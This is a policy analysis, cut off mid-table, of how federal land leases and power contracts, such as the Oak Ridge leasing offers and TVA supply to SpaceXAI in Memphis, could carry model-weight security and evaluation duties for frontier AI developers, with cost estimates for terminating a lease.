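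Leases can omit terms that Congress requires. The leasing statute requires every lease to provide for renegotiation if Congress later makes the leased property taxable by state or local governments. GAO found that four of the nine leases it studied, three from the Army and one from the Air Force, did not meet this requirement. If Congress added a safety term to the statute, someone would have to check that the signed leases included it.

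### Clause by clause at Oak Ridge

The U.S. Department of Energy leases land under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, so the military's default power to revoke does not apply. Its most detailed public offer is *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which it issued in September and revised in October. The request covers about 95 acres beside Oak Ridge National Laboratory and up to 150 acres at a former uranium enrichment plant. Its main terms follow.

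| Subject | What the department proposed |
|---|---|
| Termination | It may terminate under conditions that the lease will define |
| Entry | It may enter at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency |
| Assignments and subleases | The lessee needs written approval, which the department may withhold for "any justifiable reason" |
| Borrowing against the lease | The lessee needs written approval before it pledges the lease, the project or its cash flows |
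| End of the lease | The lessee removes the buildings and restores the land at its own cost, or the department keeps them without paying |
| Decommissioning bond | The lessee provides a bond to cover demolition and restoration |
| Security | The department monitors the lessee's security plan, may require changes, and may terminate over serious risks |

The request leaves the most important part of the termination clause, the grounds for termination, to be settled later. The lease might allow termination only for unpaid rent, abandonment and insolvency, or it might also allow it for failure to protect model weights. The lessee's bank would want fewer grounds.

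The builder needs the department's approval to pledge the lease, which gives the department some influence over that bank. As a condition of approval, the department could require the bank to accept a particular safety default and a short period for curing it. The request also restricts cross-default clauses, under which a default on one agreement counts as a default on another. The department has promised not to withhold approval of cross-default clauses unreasonably, but it made no such promise about pledging the lease.

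The decommissioning bond would pay to clear the site if the lessee failed to do so, but it would not cover harm from a safety breach, such as the theft of model weights. For the land beside the laboratory, it is also unclear when the bond would be due. One paragraph seems to require it only by the time five years of the lease remain, while another requires a bond or payment before construction starts. The lease would need to settle this, because a termination in the third year could otherwise leave the department with a half-built data center and no bond.

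The security plan is the closest thing in the request to a duty to protect model weights. Each bidder must propose a plan covering cyber, physical, supply-chain and other risks. The department expects to refine the plan with the winner, using existing standards. During the lease, the department may require further measures, including changes to the plan. If the signed lease includes this power, a lessee asked to tighten access controls in 2030 would struggle to argue that its duties were fixed at signing.

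But security counts for little in choosing the winner. It is one of 17 elements of the project plan, which is one of the two least important of the five selection factors. The department gives the most weight to the return to the government and the bidder's finances. A company with weak security could therefore do well by offering generous rent, although the department can reject a bidder over a serious risk that cannot be reduced.

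The length of the lease also affects how often the department can ask for new terms. Holland & Knight (2025) reports that the department expects an operating period of ten years or more at its Idaho site, with renewals only after a formal review. That review would be a good time to add a duty to protect model weights or allow evaluations. If the Army signed a 50-year lease, it would not have such an opportunity until the 2070s, unless the builder wanted an amendment sooner.

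### The foreign-influence clause as a model

The 2025 order that President Trump revoked would have made lessees report their investors and exclude any that officials objected to. Oak Ridge has a very similar clause. A bidder must be a US company with majority domestic ownership and must disclose the foreign connections of all project participants. The U.S. Department of Energy would keep reviewing these connections throughout the lease.

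The lessee must update a disclosure within 15 business days of learning that the facts behind it have changed. It must also give advance notice of certain events, such as new investment or debt involving a "foreign country of concern", a change of directors, or an entity from such a country gaining remote access to the project's equipment. If the department identifies a risk, it may require changes, such as removing a person or company from the project. The department may terminate the lease if it cannot sufficiently reduce a significant risk. Under the request, the department's decision on a due-diligence review "is not appealable".

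That last phrase probably rules out an appeal within the department, but it may not keep a lessee out of court, because it refers to the decision on the review, and termination is a separate step with its own conditions. A lessee could accept the department's finding that a foreign investor was risky and still sue for breach, arguing that selling the investor's shares would have solved the problem. A judge would probably give the department considerable leeway on national security, but might still be willing to review the termination.

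A duty to protect weights could use the same procedure. The lessee and the frontier developer would disclose who can access the weights and how they are protected, and would report any change, such as a new contractor receiving an administrator's password. A government office could then order the developer to remove the contractor's access, and the landlord could terminate the lease if a serious risk remained. The government would not have to prove that anyone had stolen the weights, or even that the developer had broken a particular rule.

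The procedure would need a faster deadline for actual incidents, since a thief could copy and use a model long before 15 business days had passed. It would also need a clearer standard. Congress has defined an "entity of concern" using several government lists, so a company can often check whether a prospective partner is on one. There is no comparable list of unacceptable ways to store model weights. If the clause referred only to "significant risks", a later administration could use it against a developer it disliked for other reasons. One solution would be to let officials order urgent fixes at once but require an independent review before termination.

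The existing clause might already cover model weights in some cases. The lessee would have to give advance notice if a frontier developer that counted as a project partner planned to license its model to a company in a country of concern, provided the model was in the same technology area as the project. This requirement would not work for theft, because the lessee would not know about it in advance.

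The request leaves reporting requirements to the final lease, so the department could still add a duty to report stolen weights within 72 hours. The request also prohibits activities that endanger the health and safety of the surrounding community. An official might try to apply this prohibition to the training of a dangerous model, but a court would probably read it as covering hazards such as fire and pollution, because it appears in a list of restrictions on how the lessee may use the land.

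The department made separate offers for Idaho, Savannah River and Paducah between September and October 2025. Perkins Coie found that all four solicitations focused on the same three kinds of project. The leases could still have different safety terms, because the department will negotiate each one separately.

### Interior Department land

The Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management (BLM) can grant a right-of-way, which permits a project to use public land for facilities such as power lines, pipelines and roads. The data center itself would more likely need a lease, with rights-of-way for the lines and roads that serve it. The Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976 governs both leases and rights-of-way.

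Section 506 of the act governs the suspension and termination of a right-of-way. The holder must have abandoned it or failed to comply with the law, a regulation or one of its conditions. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. BLM sends the holder written notice of the grounds and allows a reasonable time to comply.
2. If the holder does not comply and the right-of-way is an easement, which is a kind of property right, the department must hold a formal hearing. Other rights-of-way do not need one under this section.
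3. The department decides whether the violation occurred and whether it justifies suspension or termination.

The holder can generally appeal to a board within the department. BLM can order an immediate temporary suspension when necessary to protect public health, public safety or the environment. A right-of-way can also provide that it ends automatically when an agreed event occurs, and the department then does not need to hold a hearing.

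If BLM found outsiders copying weights from a data center, it might use the emergency power to suspend the right-of-way for the site's power line. It would have to argue that the theft endangered public safety, and nobody appears to have tested that argument for an AI model. The holder would reply that the violation had nothing to do with the power line. BLM could avoid this dispute by making compliance with the data center's security terms a condition of the right-of-way from the start.

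A lease of public land gives the lessee more protection. Section 302 of the act requires the lease to include a clause letting the department suspend or revoke it for a violation. The department must first give notice and hold a hearing, unless it is suspending the lease temporarily in an emergency. The violation must also have occurred on the leased land and be connected to the rights the lease grants. If a developer guarded model weights well on BLM land but badly at a private data center elsewhere, the department could not use this clause to revoke the lease because of the private site.

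### Reaching the company that trains the model

The entry requirements favor companies that build data centers. The Air Force wanted bidders that had completed at least three AI data centers in the past three years, each drawing more than 100 megawatts of new power, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force offers federal land for private-sector AI data centers*. A frontier developer that builds its own data centers might qualify, but one that rents them could only take part as a partner or tenant.

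The data center's eventual user may be unknown when the lease begins. At Oak Ridge, bidders must describe who will use the data center and what they would do if a planned customer left. Because the landlord cannot get a signature from a future user, the lease needs a way to bind whichever developer rents the building later.

A flow-down clause is the most familiar way to bind subcontractors. The Oak Ridge request contains one in its rules against kickbacks, which are payments for improper favorable treatment. The lessee must put most of those rules, including the duty to pass them on, into all its subcontracts.

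A weight-security clause copied from that one would not cover the frontier developer, because the original defines a subcontract as an agreement for obtaining supplies, materials, equipment or services. That definition includes a company that installs cooling pumps for the builder, but not a developer that rents the building, which is a customer. A safety flow-down clause would have to name subtenants and customers, including those who buy computing as a cloud service.

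Even a well-drafted flow-down clause depends on the builder to act. If the developer left model weights exposed, the Army would serve notice on the builder, which would then have to press the developer under a separate contract and might have to threaten its only tenant. The Army could ask for the right to enforce the developer's promise itself, but it would need to make sure the contract between the two companies included that right.

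A parent guarantee is a promise by a company's owner to be responsible for the company's obligations. Oak Ridge accepts one as evidence that a bidder has enough money. A guarantee would help the government collect damages if a lessee with few assets owed them, but the owner of a data-center builder may be an investment fund that has never trained a model. For safety obligations, a guarantee from the frontier developer's own parent company would be more useful. In Ohio, for example, OpenAI rents through an affiliate, and a landlord in that position could ask the parent to guarantee the affiliate's security duties. The parent would then have to pay for a breach, but the guarantee alone would not give inspectors access to its other data centers.

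A direct agreement between the agency and the frontier developer would be stronger than either. The developer would promise to protect its weights, report incidents and allow tests, and the agency could sue it for breach without going through the builder.

If the builder defaults on its lease from the Army, the developer may lose its data center even if it has paid its rent and kept its promises. Commercial landlords often deal with this through a non-disturbance agreement, which lets a subtenant stay if the main lease ends. The Army could offer a frontier developer the same protection in return for accepting the safety obligations, and the developer would lose that protection if it broke them. The Army could then remove a builder that had failed to pay rent without shutting down a developer that had met its obligations.

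The best time to ask for a direct agreement is before the developer moves in. At Oak Ridge the department must approve every sublease, and it could withhold approval until the developer had signed. But if the developer only buys computing from the lessee, it may not be a subtenant, and the lessee could argue that no approval was necessary. A lease could prevent this by requiring approval for anyone who trains or stores a frontier model at the site under any kind of contract.

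### One model trained at three sites

Suppose a frontier developer trains a model at three data centers, one on an Army base in Texas and two on private land in Virginia and Arizona. Each site holds a full copy of the weights and trains on different data, and the sites regularly exchange updates so that the copies match. The Army's lease requires the builder and the developer to protect weights stored on the base and to report any theft within 72 hours of discovering it. In June, a copy of the model appears on a foreign server.

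The Army could inspect the base, but much of the evidence it needed would be elsewhere.

| What the Army wants to prove | What it could examine at the base | What else it would need |
|---|---|---|
| The developer protected the weights badly at the base | Locks, server settings, access records | The right to audit the computers as well as enter the building |
| The thief took the copy from the base | Records of data leaving the base | Records from Virginia, Arizona and the developer's offices |
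| The developer reported the theft late | The date of the report | Internal messages that show when it discovered the theft |
| The developer trained a model above an agreed size | Chips, electricity use and work records | The amount of training at the other sites |
| Evaluators tested the model that the company uses | The version stored at the base | The versions running at the other sites |

The Army could make the stolen copy easier to identify by requiring the developer to submit a digital fingerprint (a short code calculated from a file) for each version of the weights. If the foreign copy's code matched one on record, the Army would know which version the thief had taken. But all three sites held that version, so the match would not show that the theft happened in Texas. A thief could also prevent a match by changing the file slightly, since in practice any change produces a different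 code.

A limit on training would be hard to check for a similar reason. Suppose the lease prohibits any training run above 1,000 units of computing, and the run in this example uses 1,500. If the base supplies 400 of those units, Army inspectors would see only those 400, well within the limit. The Army would also need records of the other 1,100 units, and those records belong to the developer and its private landlords.

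The Army would probably have to prove any breach it relied on to terminate, so suspicion that the thief had used the Texas site would not be enough. In *Lisbon Contractors v. United States* (1987), the Federal Circuit held that the government must show that a termination for default was justified. That case was about a construction contract, but a court would probably treat a lease similarly.

The wording of the duty can make a breach of the lease easier to prove. If the lease requires encryption and a record of everyone who opens the file, the Army can prove a breach from the servers on the base without knowing where the thief got in. If it prohibits only theft from the premises, the Army has to trace the theft. But when a lease lists specific precautions, a developer can follow them all and still be careless about one it leaves out.

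A broader clause could cover any model trained even partly at the base, wherever the developer keeps its copies. The revoked 2025 order arguably went that far. The leasing statute for military land does not limit lease terms to conduct on the premises, so the Army could probably include such a clause if it explained the connection to national defense. Under that clause, a failure in Virginia would breach the Texas lease, but the Army would still have no right to enter the Virginia building unless the developer and its landlord there had agreed.

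To get around this, the lease could require the developer to have an independent auditor check security at all three sites each year and report to the Army by a fixed date. If the developer refused the auditor entry in Virginia or the Army received no report, the Army could prove the breach without inspecting anything. The audit would also need to cover the developer's offices, since an employee there may be able to download the weights without visiting a data center.

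## What leverage does a power contract add?

A federal power contract can cover a data center on private land, where the government has no lease. In Memphis, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) has approved supplying electricity to an affiliate of SpaceXAI, the frontier developer that makes the Grok models. TVA could probably attach safety obligations to such a sale, because its statute gives it wide freedom over contract terms. But a threat to cut the power has less force against a developer with its own power plant. SpaceXAI already has gas turbines near its Memphis site, and the Army's latest offer is limited to data centers with power plants.

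### Who sells federal power

TVA, which Congress created in 1933, supplies about 10 million people in seven southeastern states. It sells mostly to local power companies, which resell to homes and businesses, but also supplies some large users directly. Congress gives it no annual funding, and virtually all its revenue comes from selling electricity, according to TVA (2026). Data centers made up 18% of its industrial load in 2025, according to Axios' *TVA pledges to tackle "electric rate fairness" as data center demand surges* (2026).

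The Energy Department has four power marketing administrations: Bonneville in the Pacific Northwest, Western Area, Southwestern and Southeastern. They mainly sell electricity from federal dams, and some of it is very cheap. Southeastern Power Administration (2026) told customers buying power from the Cumberland dams that they would pay about 1.6 cents per kilowatt-hour from April, plus a monthly charge of $4.219 per kilowatt of capacity.

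Federal law requires these administrations to offer their power first to public bodies and cooperatives, so a data center would normally buy from a local utility that buys from the administration. A safety obligation would have to pass through both contracts. Large data centers also get little of the cheapest power in the Northwest, because Bonneville has to charge a different rate for the load of any new facility that adds 10 average megawatts or more to a utility's demand within a year.

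### Supplying a frontier developer in Memphis

SpaceXAI, then called xAI, first bought electricity from Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's utility and a TVA customer. In August 2024, MLGW told TVA that it could not legally refuse the company or discriminate against it (MLGW, 2024). It urged TVA's board to approve 150 megawatts only if xAI agreed by contract to reduce stress on the grid, especially at peak times.

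TVA's board must vote on any load above 100 megawatts. It approved xAI's in November 2024, after the company had accepted terms for reducing its demand, Memphis Flyer reported. Jeff Lyash, then TVA's chief executive, said that TVA had an obligation to serve and that "our answer will always be yes", but that it could set conditions (WKMS, 2024).

The vote is a natural time to add a safety obligation, and a growing developer needs several votes. MLGW later described a second xAI request, for 150 megawatts, that the board had not yet decided on. The public may learn little about these votes. The board's February 2026 agenda in the Federal Register (2026) lists only "Load Greater than 100 MWs".

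On August 20, 2026, the board approved another load above 100 megawatts for MZX Tech, the SpaceXAI affiliate that owns the Colossus 2 site in Memphis. MZX Tech will buy power directly from TVA, and SpaceXAI will build the necessary lines and transformers, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). On November 29, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the new connection would provide "almost a gigawatt", but TVA has not confirmed that figure.

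In the direct sale, the government deals with an affiliate of the developer, whereas in most of the land leases on offer it deals with a builder. TVA could write a duty to protect model weights into its contract with the affiliate, MZX Tech. It would still want SpaceXAI itself to sign or guarantee that duty, because MZX Tech owns the land but may not control the models.

TVA has not disclosed the terms of the MZX Tech contract, but it has published part of its new data center rate. On October 1, it began moving existing and new data centers to a separate rate class, and their bills are expected to rise by about 10% on average. New or expanding data centers above 5 megawatts also pay a capacity charge of about $1.5 million per megawatt over three to five years, according to 256 Today's *TVA board approves higher power rates for data centers*. A new 100-megawatt data center would pay about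 $150 million. In November, TVA publicized a $1.7 billion data center deal under the new terms, according to *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff* (DiGangi, 2026).

Southern Alliance for Clean Energy (2026), an advocacy group, complained that the public had seen only one slide about the rate. The slide did not show whether customers must pay for a minimum amount of power, or what they would owe for leaving early. WFAE's *TVA welcomes data centers, but at a price* (2026) reports that TVA's board also gave no details on how TVA would handle a stranded asset if a data center closed. Other utilities often require minimum monthly payments, exit fees, collateral and contracts longer than ten years, according to E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026). TVA's private contracts may include similar terms.

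Some TVA customers have agreed to let TVA interrupt their supply. Under TVA's *PowerFlex Agreement*, a company can accept interruptions only in grid emergencies, or also during shortages of generating capacity. Hardiman's *TVA board to vote on powering xAI* cites a person familiar with xAI's thinking, who said before the 2024 vote that the company planned to be able to cut its load to zero when the grid was stressed. TVA could not properly use these rights to punish a safety breach, because customers granted them to protect the grid.

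The grounds for disconnecting MZX Tech are not public either. Many of TVA's local power companies have service rules that let them disconnect a customer for stealing electricity or breaking the rules or the contract. If TVA's direct contracts work similarly, TVA could disconnect a customer for breaching a safety term in its contract.

### Could a federal seller cut power over a safety breach?

TVA's best authority for imposing safety obligations is section 10 of the TVA Act, which lets the board include any power contract terms it considers "necessary or desirable" for the act's purposes. A contract can run for up to 20 years and may let the board cancel if the buyer breaks those terms. The act's opening section mentions national defense and industrial development, so TVA could defend duties to secure model weights and test models on much the same grounds as the military could in a lease.

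A developer could object that the opening section of the TVA Act is about operating the government's properties at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, and does not authorize TVA to police software. No court appears to have decided whether TVA can impose this kind of term. TVA's argument would be much stronger if the buyer had accepted the term at signing.

Without a safety term, TVA would have little basis for disconnecting a customer that paid its bills. In *Thacker v. TVA* (2019), a boating accident case, the Supreme Court treated TVA like a private company for liability arising from its commercial activities, including selling electricity. SpaceXAI could probably sue in an ordinary federal court and ask a judge to order TVA to keep supplying it. By contrast, a company whose lease the Army had wrongly ended would usually get only money damages.

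A public utility may also have to follow a fair procedure before it disconnects a customer. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the utility had repeatedly cut off a couple's service during a dispute over double billing. The Supreme Court held that the couple had a property right in continued service because Tennessee law allowed disconnection only for cause, and that the utility had to tell them how to dispute the bill before cutting them off. A TVA contract that allowed disconnection only for cause would probably give a data center similar protection, so TVA could not cut the power as soon as an auditor found an unencrypted copy of the weights.

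TVA's duty to treat customers alike is limited. Its statute requires local power companies to charge customers of the same class without discrimination, and TVA may cancel the contract of a company that discriminates. TVA itself has considerable freedom to define the classes and set the rates. In *Holbrook v. TVA* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit held that courts could not review TVA's rate decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act. A separate class for frontier developers would be more unusual, because it would be based on the danger their models pose to the public instead of the cost of supplying the developers with power.

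Local utilities and the power marketing administrations have less room to set safety terms. Memphis Light, Gas and Water told the Tennessee Valley Authority in a 2024 letter that its role was "constrained to the provision of utilities". The Flood Control Act of 1944, which governs much of the electricity the administrations sell, directs them to encourage its wide use at the lowest possible rates consistent with sound business principles. That provision does not mention national defense, so an administration would probably want a new statute before it cut off a data center's power over its handling of model weights.

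Power contracts may be easier to tighten than leases. TVA's new rate applies to existing data centers as well as new ones, and BPA (2025) announced higher Bonneville rates for fiscal years 2026 to 2028. A contract could likewise let TVA update a security standard by board vote. But another vote could lower the standard, and President Trump appointed a majority of the current board, according to WPLN.

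### When the Mobile-Sierra presumption applies

Regulators have less power than usual to change the negotiated rates in some power contracts. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale sales by private power companies and can normally replace an unreasonable rate. In *Federal Power Commission v. Sierra Pacific Power Co.* (1956), Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) had agreed to supply another utility at a low price for 15 years, then tried to raise the price before the term ended.

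The Supreme Court held that the regulator could not change the rate merely because it was unprofitable for PG&E. It had to find harm to the public interest, such as an excessive burden on other customers. This ruling and a gas case decided the same day established the Mobile-Sierra presumption, under which FERC must presume that a freely negotiated wholesale rate is reasonable. In *Morgan Stanley Capital Group v. Public Utility District No. 1 of Snohomish County* (2008), the Court applied the presumption to buyers that wanted to get out of expensive contracts.

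The Federal Power Act exempts federal agencies from this system, so the presumption does not apply to TVA or the power marketing administrations.

| Seller | Typical buyer | Limits on refusing or favoring customers | Mobile-Sierra? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVA | Local power companies, some large users | Contract terms must serve the TVA Act; local companies must treat each class alike | No |
| Power marketing administrations | Public bodies and cooperatives | Public bodies and cooperatives come first | No, though FERC has a limited role in approving rates |
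| City utility such as MLGW | Homes and businesses | State law on service and disconnection | No |
| Private utility selling to a data center | The final user | State law and regulators | No |
| Private generator selling to a utility | A company that resells the power | Federal ban on undue discrimination | Usually |

At the Energy Department's Paducah site, the presumption could protect the price if NextEra sold power from its plants to the wholesale cooperative. The presumption would do little to protect a safety obligation, because it limits FERC's power to change rates and has no clear connection to a promise about model weights.

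### Surcharges for poor planning

Under the Energy Policy Act of 1992, customers of the Western Area Power Administration (WAPA) must, in return for federal power, prepare plans that compare new sources of electricity with alternatives such as saving energy. They submit a plan every five years and report their progress every year. According to WAPA's *Integrated Resource Planning Guidelines*, the agency writes this duty into its contracts with long-term customers.

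Under the penalties published in the Federal Register (1995), a customer that does not comply pays a surcharge on its monthly bill of 10% for the first 12 months, 20% for the next 12 and 30% after that. After the first year, Western may instead cut the customer's power by 10%.

WAPA must give the customer written notice with its reasons. The customer then has 30 days to show a good-faith effort to comply, according to WAPA's *Western's Energy Services Program*. Under the regulation on FindLaw, an appeal delays the surcharge. The surcharge ends once the customer fixes the deficiency.

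It is unclear whether Western has ever imposed a surcharge or cut a customer's power on these grounds. If it rarely has, that would be only weak evidence that the penalties deter violations, because a utility can comply fairly easily by writing an acceptable plan and making an honest effort to follow it.

Western introduced the penalties when it extended its customers' power commitments, which gave the customers a reason to accept them. TVA could similarly ask for safety obligations when a developer wants more power. Under Western's new program, the penalties in older contracts stayed in effect until the parties changed them.

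The Western program is only a partial precedent for AI. Congress required the planning, the planning is directly about electricity, and the duty falls on utilities rather than their customers. A 10% cut also hurts a utility partly because it may have to replace cheap federal power with more expensive power. A data center that pays TVA the full cost of its supply would have no such discount to lose. At an assumed price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 100-megawatt data center running all year would spend about $53 million on electricity. A 10% surcharge would add about $5 million, which a company spending billions on chips could easily afford.

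### San Francisco and the Raker Act

The Raker Act of 1913 attached a permanent condition to a grant of federal land. It allowed San Francisco to build a reservoir in Yosemite National Park, with an aqueduct and hydroelectric plants, but prohibited the city from letting a private company resell the water or power. If the city tried to, the grant would revert to the government.

The city opened a large power plant in 1925, but its transmission line stopped on the far side of San Francisco Bay. The city had no network to supply homes and businesses, so it delivered the electricity to PG&E, which sold it to its customers and paid the city. Their contract described PG&E as the city's agent. Interior Secretary Harold Ickes decided in 1935 that the arrangement violated the act, and the government sued two years later.

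In *United States v. City and County of San Francisco* (1940), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one for the government. It held that the city had given PG&E the right to resell the power, whatever the contract called the arrangement. Congress could attach this condition because the Constitution gives it control of federal property. The city argued that Interior officials had earlier accepted the arrangement, but the Court held that officials could not bind the government to something the law prohibited. It approved an injunction ordering the city to end the arrangement, and the city kept its rights to the land.

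The city still needed a way to deliver its power. Voters had repeatedly refused to borrow money for a public network, and they refused again in 1941. The government allowed more time, and during the Second World War the city sold power to a government-built aluminum plant. In 1945 Ickes accepted an arrangement in which the city supplied power to its own services, sold power to irrigation districts, and paid PG&E to use its lines. PG&E kept supplying most homes and businesses. In 2019 the city offered $2.5 billion for PG&E's local network, and PG&E refused.

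The condition was still enforceable after 27 years and several changes of president, which is encouraging for a safety obligation that Congress writes into a statute. But the strongest penalty was impractical, because taking back the land would have threatened San Francisco's water supply. The injunction stopped the unlawful sales but did not give residents the public electricity service that the act's supporters had wanted. Residents later sued to enforce the act themselves, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held in *Starbuck v. City and County of San Francisco* (1977) that they had no standing.

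An AI safety obligation might be easier to enforce than San Francisco's obligation, which required a city power network. A court could order a developer to admit evaluators or an auditor within days. The San Francisco case is a better precedent for conditions on land than for cutting off electricity, because the city generated the power itself.

### Cutting power compared with ending a lease

A seller can restore power much more easily than a landlord can restore a terminated lease. This makes disconnection a less drastic threat than termination, at least where the data center depends on the seller for power.

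| | Cutting power | Ending the lease |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to disconnect, after any notice and hearing that the law or contract requires | Usually months, with time for the lessee and lender to cure the breach |
| Reversibility | The seller can reconnect the site within hours or days | The builder may need a new lease and new loans |
| Harm to others | Other tenants and cloud customers may lose service, and a sudden drop in demand can disturb the grid | Lenders and tenants may lose their rights to the site |
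| Substitutes | Batteries and on-site plants, if the developer has enough | Another data center, if the developer can find one |

Neither penalty would recover stolen weights. A power cut could stop a training run in Memphis, but the developer could resume it later from a saved copy or move it to another data center. Disconnection would be more useful against a developer that refused to admit evaluators, if power were restored as soon as the developer let them in.

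The grid would need time to adjust to a planned disconnection. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data center demand in northern Virginia dropped off the grid at once after a power line fault, and grid operators had to reduce generation to compensate. TVA could avoid a sudden drop like that by ordering a gradual reduction over several hours. If the building had separate circuits, TVA could also cut the developer's power without cutting other tenants' power, although a cloud operator might run the developer's work and a hospital's records on the same equipment.

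TVA would lose money too. A customer using a full gigawatt would pay TVA about $526 million a year at the same assumed price. If TVA had built power plants for that customer, other customers might have to cover some of the cost. The new capacity charge reduces this risk, but TVA depends on electricity sales, so its directors would still have a reason to avoid a long disconnection.

The customer could not easily switch to another utility, because FERC generally cannot order TVA to carry an outside supplier's electricity to a customer within TVA's territory. A developer in Memphis that lost TVA's supply would need its own generation.

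### Power plants next to the data center

SpaceXAI has prepared for limited grid power. *TVA likely to be backup power for xAI* (Hardiman, 2025) reported that TVA might not supply much electricity to the company. In August 2026 MLGW was supplying less than 160 megawatts to the company's two Memphis campuses. Voltgrid News also reported that Mississippi had upheld an air permit for 41 gas turbines, with 1.2 gigawatts of capacity, at the Southaven plant that serves Colossus 2.

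A July satellite image showed 720 large Tesla batteries at the site, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*. These could let the campus leave the grid for four hours at TVA's request, according to Novaknown's *AI’s Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026). The batteries would give the company time to shut down safely or increase its own generation, but they could not power a long training run without recharging.

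If the new connection delivered the gigawatt Musk described, losing it would hurt the developer much more than losing today's supply. Suppose Colossus 2 came to use 2 gigawatts, half of it from TVA. With the Southaven plant running at full capacity, a disconnection would leave the developer with about 60% of the electricity it needed. The developer might pause some training and keep serving customers. TVA's leverage therefore depends on how much computing the developer would have to stop, and for how long.

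The Army's November 2026 offer leaves an outside power seller with even less leverage. It requires 14 days of backup power to protect the base during an attack or a storm, but the same backup could keep a site running for two weeks if the seller disconnected it over safety. At Savannah River, the planned generation is about twice what the data center would need.

On-site generation may strengthen the landlord's position. If the power plant is also on leased federal land, ending the lease would take away both the developer's building and its electricity. An agency that wants to use power cuts as a penalty could include terms for the plant in the lease, such as a right to order a temporary reduction in the power it supplies after a serious breach. The plant's lenders would want strict limits on that right, because the plant earns money only when it sells power.

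In Ohio, the Commerce Department may become part-owner of the gas plants for SB Energy's campus. If the final agreements gave it a say in the power contract, it could ask for safety obligations that also covered the buildings on private land.

### The government as a buyer of power

The government could also promise to buy electricity from a plant built for a data center. Under 10 U.S.C. 2922a, the military can sign energy contracts for up to 30 years. If the Army agreed to buy 50 megawatts around the clock at an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, it would pay about $35 million a year. A reliable federal customer would help the plant's owner borrow, so the Army could ask for safety obligations in return.

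As a buyer, the Army could withhold payment if the contract made payment conditional on compliance. But the plant's owner might have no control over the neighboring frontier developer. The power contract would need to link payments to the developer's conduct, and the owner would want the developer to promise to cover any resulting loss.

If the Army stopped buying, the plant could also sell the 50 megawatts elsewhere, perhaps to a data center short of power. An Army promise to buy the power only if the data center closed or failed to pay would be worth more to the plant's lenders, because they would most need another customer then. The Army could make this promise conditional on the developer's safety record, but the lenders would worry about losing it over a breach they could not prevent. They might insist on a right to replace the developer to keep the promise in force.

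## How much would a developer lose if its lease were terminated?

If the government ended the lease of a one-gigawatt data center in its first year of operation, the companies involved could lose about $23.5 billion. Most of the loss would fall on the builder and its lenders, who paid for buildings that can't be moved. A frontier developer that only rents computing there would lose access to the site, which could cost it anywhere from almost nothing to tens of billions of dollars, depending on how easily it can find computing elsewhere.

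These figures come from a hypothetical example. In 2027 the Army leases land for a data center with its own gas plant. The data center's capacity is one gigawatt, the same as the one the National Nuclear Security Administration plans at Savannah River. The Army later exercises its right to end the lease over a breach, so it owes no compensation. The calculation starts with a single lessee that owns everything on the site, then divides the loss among several companies.

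### What the site costs and earns

Most 2026 estimates of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center fall between $35 billion and $50 billion. In October the broker Bernstein put the cost at $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion, depending on the chips, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $38 billion, and Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos use $50 billion in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (2026).

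Part of the difference comes from what people mean by a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling.

The example uses a middle figure of $41 billion from Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), *Financing the AI Buildout*. About $27 billion of that pays for chips and other computing equipment, and the other $14 billion for the real estate and its power infrastructure.

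The gas plant is harder to price, because Epoch AI assumes that a site takes all its power from the grid. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports a Bernstein breakdown in which generators and turbines make up about 6% of a $35 billion total, or $2.1 billion. The example uses $2 billion for turbines and assumes another $1 billion for foundations, pipes and installation. A plant that had to power the whole site without interruption could cost much more. The 2 gigawatts planned at Savannah River, which would start with gas and move to nuclear power, would also cost much more.

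| Asset | Cost | Can the owner move it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $27 billion | Yes, to a building with enough power and cooling |
| Gas turbines | $2 billion | Yes |
| Turbine foundations, pipes and installation | $1 billion | No |
| Buildings, substations, cooling and grid connection | $14 billion | No, though the owner could resell some equipment |

The owner could therefore remove $29 billion of its $44 billion investment and would have to leave $15 billion behind. The $15 billion slightly overstates the loss, because the owner could sell some of the power equipment. McKinsey's *Beyond compute* (2025) puts power equipment at 35% to 40% of a data center's non-computing costs, which would be about $5 billion here. If the owner sold half of that equipment at half price, it would recover about $1.25 billion. It would recover nothing from construction labor, engineering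 and design, which the report puts at 22% to 25% of those costs.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the owner could rent out the computing for about $12 billion in a normal year, assuming a price of $3 per chip per hour, which they call conservative. Epoch AI estimates that a similar site costs $8.5 billion a year, including a return on the money invested. That leaves a profit of about $3.5 billion a year.

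### The loss at three dates

The loss from termination has four parts:

> loss = fixed investment not recovered + cost of restoring the site + value the chips lose while idle + profit lost until replacement capacity runs

The example assumes that the buildings last 20 years and lose the same amount of value each year, so half of the $15 billion fixed investment is left after ten years. The lessee must also clear the land, as in the Oak Ridge offer, at an assumed cost of $0.5 billion.

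Chips lose value much faster. *Financing the Data Center Boom* (Kohli, Solomakhina and colleagues, 2026) gives an average life of around seven years but notes that some people expect as little as three. With a life of six years, $27 billion of chips lose $4.5 billion of value a year, even if they are never used.

Lost profit means the $3.5 billion a year left after all costs, because the rest of the formula already includes the lost buildings and the aging chips. Suppose the owner needs two years to get a replacement site running, and can house half of its chips elsewhere until then at about the same cost as before.

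| Billions of dollars | Before construction | First year of operation | End of year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed investment not recovered | 0.2 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| Restoring the site | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
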